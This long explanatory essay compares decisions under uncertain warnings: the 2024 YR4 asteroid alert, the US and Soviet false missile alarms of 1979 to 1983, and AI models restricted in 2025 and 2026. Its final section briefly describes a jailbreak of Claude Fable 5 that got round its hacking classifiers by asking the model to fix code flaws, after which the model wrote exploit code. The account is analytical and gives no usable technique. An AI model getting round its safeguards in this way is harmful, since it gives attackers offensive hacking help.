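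A forecast is well calibrated if about 3% of the events it gives a 3% chance actually happen. In such a forecast, the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal today's. If astronomers could tell that the number would go up on average, they should already have raised it. An increase in the impact probability from 1.3% to 1.9% is therefore no reason to expect 2.5% next, unlike an increase in weekly Ebola cases, which is a good reason to expect still more the following week.

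It also limits how often an alarm can escalate. An asteroid at 1.3% has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%, since otherwise the average would be above 1.3%. Its chance of reaching 3.1% is at most 42%, so the rise that followed the notification was fairly ordinary. The earlier climb was more unusual, because at most one in 62 asteroids that start at 0.05% should ever reach 3.1%. No asteroid had seemed as threatening since Apophis, a much larger one that peaked at 2.7% in 2004.

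Borzych reports that in mid-January a simulation by Davide Farnocchia, who computes orbits for NASA, gave a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass 1%. But the impact probability was then no more than about 0.5%, so the chance that it would double could not have been above about 50%. Either the simulation did not match the published estimate or Borzych misdescribes the simulation.

Astronomers foresaw that the impact probability might rise before it fell. On 22 January Paul Chodas of NASA wrote that it might reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". A week later, IAWN warned in its notification that the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by the spring but would more likely fall below 1%. At a committee meeting on 4 February, Farnocchia presented simulations in which it would probably end up below 0.1% (IAWN 2025). One miss cannot prove that the 3.1%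 estimate was well calibrated, but these forecasts were made before the probability fell and were broadly right.

The line with equally likely points does not explain why the fall was so sudden. In reality the possible positions are closer to a bell curve, with the best estimate in the middle and less likely positions further out. If d is the distance from the best estimate to Earth and σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of the curve's width, the chance of an impact is roughly

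p ≈ 0.4 × (12,742 / σ) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

This leaves out Earth's gravity, which makes it a slightly larger target. As σ shrinks, the middle term grows because Earth takes up more of the curve. The last term shrinks because Earth is further out in the tail, and eventually it shrinks much faster. The probability is highest when σ equals d. For an asteroid that will miss by 100,000 km, with the best estimate already correct, the numbers are:

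| Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 300,000 km | 1.6% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | below 0.01% |

After the estimated impact risk peaks, astronomers therefore only need to halve the uncertainty twice for the risk to nearly disappear. They can do that in a few nights on large telescopes.

The 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon probably arose in the same way. Webb's observations in 2026 reduced the uncertainty more than thirtyfold, to 800 km, so it was previously at least 24,000 km. That is close to the 22,900 km by which the asteroid will miss, and a near miss looks most dangerous when the uncertainty is about equal to the miss distance.

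### Why SMPAG could wait

By the end of January the asteroid seemed to meet every criterion for planning a space mission. The possible impact was less than eight years away, its probability was above 1%, and the best size estimates were a little over 50 metres. SMPAG's rules allow brightness to be used when an asteroid's size is uncertain, and this one was well above the brightness limit. SMPAG nevertheless agreed on 31 January that it was too early to act. On 5 February it called specific recommendations for missions "premature" and planned to look again in late April or early May, or sooner if the threat grew.

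Borzych describes the criteria as guidance that SMPAG was free not to follow. According to the notes of an October 2025 meeting (IAWN, 2025), SMPAG's chair, Detlef Koschny, explained that the group never reached the planning stage because the probability was just above 1% for only a few weeks. His account understates the probability, which peaked at 3.1%, but the decision to wait was sound because telescopes could follow the asteroid until at least April and would probably show by then whether it would hit Earth.

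A short delay would also have made the asteroid only slightly harder to deflect. Deflecting an asteroid means changing its speed very slightly, years ahead, so that the difference adds up. The change needed is roughly the distance the asteroid has to shift divided by the time left. Suppose a spacecraft takes four years to build, launch and reach the asteroid, and has to shift it by Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A decision in early February 2025 would leave almost 3.9 years for the push to work, so a change of about 5.2 cm per second would be enough. Waiting until early May would raise that to 5.6 cm per second, but would allow three more months of observations, which would probably make the mission unnecessary.

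Waiting for the next observations after that would have been far more costly. If the asteroid had faded from view in spring 2025 with a 10% chance of impact, ground-based telescopes could not have improved the estimate until June 2028. Under the same assumptions, a decision at that point would leave only six months for the push to work, and the asteroid's speed would have to change by about 39 cm per second, more than seven times as much. SMPAG would have had to choose in 2025 between planning a mission that would probably prove unnecessary and losing most of its chance to deflect the asteroid. (Webb did manage to see it in 2026, but nobody could have counted on that.)

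Even a prompt decision might not have left enough time for a mission. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, led a study of what could have been done if the probability had kept rising. In theory a spacecraft could have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, but Barbee concluded that nobody can currently prepare such a mission that quickly. Koschny thought starting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging, though not necessarily too late.

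Planning on paper is much cheaper than building a spacecraft, so SMPAG would have lost little by starting at 1%, as its own rule recommends. Several teams did begin planning informally. NASA specialists studied possible damage and missions, and Japan's space agency examined whether Hayabusa2, a spacecraft already in flight, could deflect the asteroid. The response was in effect staged, with these studies under way while decisions about expensive missions waited.

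Waiting may have lost some useful measurements early on, though. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance far more precisely than an ordinary telescope can, but only while the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, and NASA did not confirm that the asteroid had reached Torino level 1 until around that day. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that an alert by 28 December would probably have led to a detection, which might have kept the asteroid off level 1 altogether. The three people who operate the radar were away for the holidays, so this was always unlikely. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have followed the asteroid for a few days longer, but it collapsed in 2020. According to Farnocchia, Arecibo alone could have achieved by 2 January the precision that optical telescopes reached only in May.

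Users of an infrared telescope in Hawaii also missed the chance to observe the asteroid because they had not heard about it. The threshold for gathering more evidence should therefore be much lower than the threshold for warning governments. Two or three asteroids a year are rated level 1, so alerting a radar crew to each one would disrupt only a few evenings.

### What the agencies changed

NASA's planetary defence office commissioned Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review the episode. Borzych interviewed 36 specialists, went through 900 emails and concluded that NASA and IAWN had followed all the notification rules. The office was in effect reviewing itself, after an outcome that made everyone look good, so the review's praise deserves some caution. A useful exception is that Borzych treated the missed radar observations as a fault even though the asteroid turned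 out to be harmless.

The review's main proposal was to alert observers earlier, possibly automatically when an asteroid reaches Torino level 1. IAWN tried this in April 2025 with another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which reached level 1 and dropped back to 0 a few days later.

Nobody seems to have proposed changing the 1% threshold for warnings. Borzych found that exercises usually start mission planning at Torino level 1, which had proved premature in practice, and recommended changing the exercises and their guidance to match reality. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the thresholds as "Completed and applied". That overstates how the planning threshold was applied, because SMPAG had decided not to act on it. If SMPAG would wait again in the same situation, it could write that into the rule, for example by starting formal planning when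 an asteroid is about to fade from view with its impact probability still above 1%. IAWN had already adopted a similar rule for its messages about 2024 YR4, planning to notify governments again if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded.

Public messages caused more difficulty. NASA and ESA coordinated what they published and sometimes briefly withheld figures while the centres resolved their differences. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA asked outside groups not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit, arguing that they were premature and left out the far larger region of space where it would pass safely. But the orbital data were public, and IAWN's notification listed the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. An amateur drew a fairly accurate map,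 a newspaper redrew it to include countries that were never at risk, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

Borzych suggests approving some basic facts in advance, such as an asteroid's size, impact probability and next approach, so that NASA can publish them without waiting for senior officials. This would speed up publication, but it would not explain why the probability kept changing, which was the question journalists asked most often. The agencies could answer it by publishing the range of values the probability might take over the following weeks. NASA's leaders had that information throughout from Farnocchia's simulations, and Borzych found that it improved the advice they received.

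IAWN and SMPAG have not yet agreed on new communication guidelines. IAWN's *Summary* (2026), from a committee meeting that February, records strong support for a workshop on the subject after SMPAG's next exercise. The committee also decided that possible impacts on the Moon do not require formal alerts, though it might notify at a higher level if people there were in danger.

Warnings are likely to become more common. NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, due for launch no earlier than September 2027, and the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should find about ten times as many near-Earth asteroids as current telescopes do. Specialists told Borzych to expect between several level 1 asteroids a year and one a month, although the new telescopes may also rule them out faster. IAWN is considering a scenario with an impact probability above 10% for its next big exercise, in 2027. Emergency services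 would have to start planning at that level, which no real asteroid large enough to meet the rule has yet reached.

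## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

After an asteroid warning, astronomers may have weeks to take better measurements. A government warned of a nuclear attack has only minutes to decide how to respond, and if it launches missiles on a false alarm, it starts a nuclear war. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems several times reported attacks that weren't happening. Officers recognised these alarms as false, but in the American cases aircraft had already taken off or started their engines.

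### Three levels of conference

The United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars, which tracked the missile itself some minutes later. The two rely on different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the command post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

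When a reading looked odd, officers at the four posts held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of call and gives the number of calls at each.

| Conference | Who took part | When officers called it | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | Any ambiguous reading, or a change to the sensors | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
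| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander thought a threat possible | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | The threat persisted | 0 (and none before) |

Possible threats therefore came up about every four days. The alarm was tiered, and some steps to protect aircraft and commanders began well below the level at which the president joined.

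One of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the line at 4 a.m. One of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) calls it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A second radar might have tracked the same debris, so checking whether a satellite had detected a launch would have been a better test.

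### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million. A sensor catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one out of every thousand periods without an attack. In a billion periods, the sensor would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore 990 in roughly 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. The alarm raises the probability of an attack almost a thousandfold, but attacks are so rare that the alarm is still almost certainly false.

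A second, independent sensor of the same quality would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 1,000 of the million false alarms, so when both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50%. If the first raises an alarm and the second is working but shows nothing, the chance is about one in 100,000.

This result depends heavily on the two sensors failing independently. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms came from a fault that also set off the second, the two would agree on about 101,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and the chance of attack when they agreed would be only 1%. If they always failed together, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 0.1%.

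The satellites and radars were fairly independent of each other, but NORAD's computers handled the data from both. A fault in those computers could make a false attack appear on several screens at once. As a safeguard, the satellites and the main radar for spotting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four command posts.

### November 1979: a test on the live screens

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified documents, traces the false warning to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. The simulation had somehow reached the live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command posts. This account corrects newspaper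 reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, described the next few minutes to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that would be impossible in a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

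The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, although the test data ran for only three. The gap may be the time between the conference's judgement and NORAD's formal one. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which contradicts both accounts.

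Ten fighters took off anyway, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary warnings. Brown was writing within two weeks and had the records, but he also had a motive to reassure the president. It is therefore unclear how far the alarm reached the nuclear forces.

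The warning may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounted Brzezinski's version in a memoir. In that version, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story is second-hand, and the missile counts vary between accounts. If it is right, the command posts had the decisive evidence in the first minute, but it took several more minutes to reach Brzezinski, who would have woken the president.

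Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that reportedly nobody had told the president or the defense secretary about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took it more seriously and worried about American "complacency" over false alerts.

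NORAD investigated for four months. Hartinger (1980), its commander, reported that the failure could not be reproduced and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it. Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without first giving warning. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had been refused for lack of funds. A separate test site opened in September 1980.

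### June 1980: the faulty chip

By then NORAD had suffered another series of false alarms, which investigators traced to a 46-cent chip. The chip was in equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD continuously sent those posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted.

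The false warnings on 3 June 1980 lasted half an hour. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter four days after the warnings.

| Minutes from first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m.) | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
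| Soon after | The screen clears, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | The screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed, and the officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

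Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The data also showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which anyone in the Pentagon could tell was untrue. When SAC telephoned NORAD, staff there saw no missiles on their own screens. Those screens received the data by another route, so the staff also could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

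The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also automatically put Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to launch. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. In Washington, the president's command plane had taxied into position, according to a fact sheet attached to Brzezinski (1980), but the duty officer kept it on the ground.

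On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and succeeded when the false missile warnings returned at 3:38 p.m. New software meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again, even though engineers were looking for this error. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack. This time the officers went no further than a missile display conference, and the president's command plane did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

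In response to the inquiries, NORAD removed the missile counts from its routine line checks and added a screen showing what it was sending. The command posts set up a permanent voice line so that any of them could quickly warn the others of a false display. SAC stopped relying on the computer's output alone. Under a new rule recorded in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, SAC would wait for NORAD to report medium or high confidence, or for data direct from the sensors. In GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, Congress's auditors thought the changes to messages and error checks should prevent a repeat, but they still considered the computer equipment that NORAD had to use inadequate. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and that some unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert.

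### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that human judgement had corrected the machines and that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent precaution. Peter Huessy, who writes in support of nuclear deterrence, cites their report in Warrior Maven as evidence that people greatly exaggerate such near misses, since no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

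That seems right for June 1980, but it is weaker evidence about the next alarm, because only four alarms had reached a threat assessment conference. Even if each had a 10% chance of going to the top level, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of them did. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

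The chip failure could well have coincided with real launches. On the night of 14 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed hundreds of missiles. Officers could still have worked out the truth, but they could not have relied on an absence of launches in the sensor data.

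An alarm is also more likely to be real during a crisis. If tension raised the chance of attack before any alarm from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same single alarm would mean about a 50% chance of attack, and about 1% would remain even if the second sensor showed nothing. In 1979 officers were sceptical from the start partly because relations were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. They were right to take that into account, but it makes their calm a poor guide to how they would have reacted in a crisis.

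Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers, who had been good at recognising bad data, might not have recognised a real attack that arrived in the middle of it. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

US-Soviet relations were extremely tense in the autumn of 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the secret centre that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled a red screen with the word "launch" and a reliability rating of "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the alert changed to "missile strike".

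All five detections came from one satellite system, so they were not independent evidence. According to UPI (2019), sunlight glaring off high clouds caused them. An American first strike would also presumably have involved far more than five missiles.

Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launches and found none. Ground radar could not confirm them either, he told the Associated Press in an interview carried by The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than in 1979, when American radars detected no missiles. Soviet radars could detect American missiles only late in their flight, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes even if the attack was real. Petrov reported the alarm as false, though he put the odds at only 50/50.

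Accounts of that night differ. In a film, Petrov refuses to be responsible for a nuclear war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), which carries the same interview, he said he'd had no time to think about that and was just judging how reliable the computer was. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* states that he did not report the alarm to his superiors. Petrov said he told his commander that the system was giving false information. His account is more believable because passing on a judgement about the alarm was his job, and the system may have sent the alarm up the chain automatically.

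It is also doubtful that he was the last barrier to war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes what should have happened if he had confirmed the attack. The General Staff would have checked the alarm and called the country's leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

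Podvig's account of the procedure is more persuasive than the popular claim that a retaliatory strike was almost certain. But it relies largely on memoirs and interviews, because hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available. Frightened leaders also might not have followed the procedure. After the alarm, the defence minister spoke sternly to the system's chief designer. Any other changes the Soviet Union made are much harder to trace than NORAD's repairs.

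### When waiting could be too late

Military planners have a serious objection to waiting for better evidence. Land-based missiles took about 30 minutes to reach America from the Soviet Union, but missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy radars, bombers and command posts. A country that waited for proof might have little left to respond with, or nobody left to give the order. An enemy who expected this might be more tempted to attack, so being ready to launch on warning could make an attack less likely. A calculation made only after the alarm has sounded leaves out this deterrent effect.

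The cost–loss rule needs adjusting here, because acting on a false alarm causes a disaster of its own. Call L the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, W the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, and p the probability that the attack is real. Launching at once has the lower expected loss only if

p > L / (L + W).

If the loss from waiting equals the loss from a mistaken war, p must be above 50%, and even with the two agreeing sensors in the earlier example it is just below that. If the loss from waiting is a tenth as large, p must be above 91%. W, the loss from waiting, should be well below the total harm of the attack, since retaliating does not save people from missiles already in flight.

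Governments can reduce W by building forces that survive a first strike, such as submarines at sea. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders were therefore under little pressure to use their missiles before losing them, and could wait for explosions.

Starting bombers' engines is a staged response with a similar purpose. It protects the planes without sending them to attack. Hart and Goldwater defended it as protection, since crews had only minutes to escape. But the other side may mistake such precautions for preparations to attack. In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and begin a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

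Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air or space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. He also thinks Russia's basic procedures have probably not changed, because the Soviet Union's reasons for waiting still apply.

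## AI models restricted before harm was shown, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put extra safeguards on a model without having established that it needed them. In June 2026 the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models after learning of a way around the safeguards on one of them. Both decisions used a pre-harm trigger, a threshold that a dangerous event or capability can meet before anyone comes to harm. American officers could check a missile warning against other sensors within minutes, but people worried about a new AI model have no such check, because the danger lies in what someone might do with it months later.

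### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports, which a large group of experts writes for governments, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. In the law firm Wiggin's summary, policymakers can act on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for enough evidence and intervene too late. The 2026 report warns that governments that act early may get stuck with measures that don't work.

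Waiting was useful with asteroid 2024 YR4 because more observations narrowed its possible path. It is much less useful for judging whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a dangerous model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. The chance of a year without an attack is then 97% if the model is dangerous and 99% if it is harmless, so a government learns almost nothing from a quiet year. Most of the useful evidence has to come from tests, which measure what a model can do but not how people will use it.

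Ordinary risk planning can miss such dangers. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers have responded to the dilemma with capability thresholds. Under these rules, a developer adds specified safeguards once a model can do a named dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk ratings, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All three companies have committed to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, and have named who decides.

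Under ASL-2, its baseline safety level, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded against opportunistic theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. ASL-3 requires defences that could stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must move up a level if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who thinks the model is safe. The Independent Panel wanted a similar burden of proof for new respiratory viruses.

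### Claude Opus 4 and the "High" rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company worried that a novice terrorist might use the model to build a far more destructive weapon than they could without it. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said.

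Whether "we can't rule it out" is a sensible standard depends on the precaution's cost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give a novice real help. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent an average loss of 100 units from a dangerous model, the cost–loss threshold is 1%, and the developer should add them. If they cost 10 units, the threshold is 10%, and the developer can leave them off.

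Anthropic had made its own precaution easier by starting early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them, because it expected that a later model might. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the company also restricted outbound network traffic to make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic paid for this work. Some scientists with legitimate questions presumably met more refusals, but they could still use the model for everything else.

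The company could also return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need the higher level. That seems unlikely to happen often, because fewer models will fall clearly below the threshold as they get better at science. A standard that restricts models when danger can't be ruled out will therefore probably apply to every leading model.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its "High" rating for biology as a precaution. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research institute, reports that major developers released models with stronger safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies' agreement is only weak evidence that the danger was real, since each acted on a risk it could not rule out, but it suggests that Anthropic's caution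 was not unusual.

The commitments have changed over time. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for that model, a claim that was hard for outsiders to assess without a definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

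Mengesha describes a further relaxation of Anthropic's commitments, which lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them. This makes some sense, because Anthropic's safeguards prevent less harm if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

### The order of 12 June 2026

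A year later Anthropic released two versions of a much more capable model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations so that they could find flaws before attackers did and fix them. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Within days Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got round these safeguards.

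The table combines the company's account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, about 5:20 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
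| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The warning reached the government partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, which makes a commercial motive for the warning less likely. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

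Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

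The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the afternoon went, and nearly all the sources cited here had a reason to blame the other side. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to deal with the problem and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". People close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had explained why the jailbreak was minor, and that the government had known about the release in advance. One told Axios that officials had not objected to the release, and another, quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted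 to foreign military intelligence*, said they had approved it.

The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Gold (2026) adds in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans* that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign nationals from working on such models, though the idea never reached a draft. This history would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public and did not depend on Fable's safeguards.

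Since February the administration and Anthropic had also been fighting over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

### What the jailbreak showed

The government published very little evidence. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he gave no specific details, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Six days later, Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that there was still no official explanation.

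Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report therefore comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert the company showed it to. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

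On 12 June Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. On 30 June it added that the model had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Officials therefore had somewhat more reason for concern than the first statement suggested. But by then Anthropic had tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

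If that is right, blocking this technique prevented almost no harm, however likely misuse was, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and Chinese military intelligence could have got it from a Chinese company. The government's better argument is that a small jailbreak was a sign of more serious ones to come. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking dangerous capabilities were imminent. Anthropic itself had said that hacking skills like those of Mythos were too dangerous for general release, so a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of them, could have done great damage.

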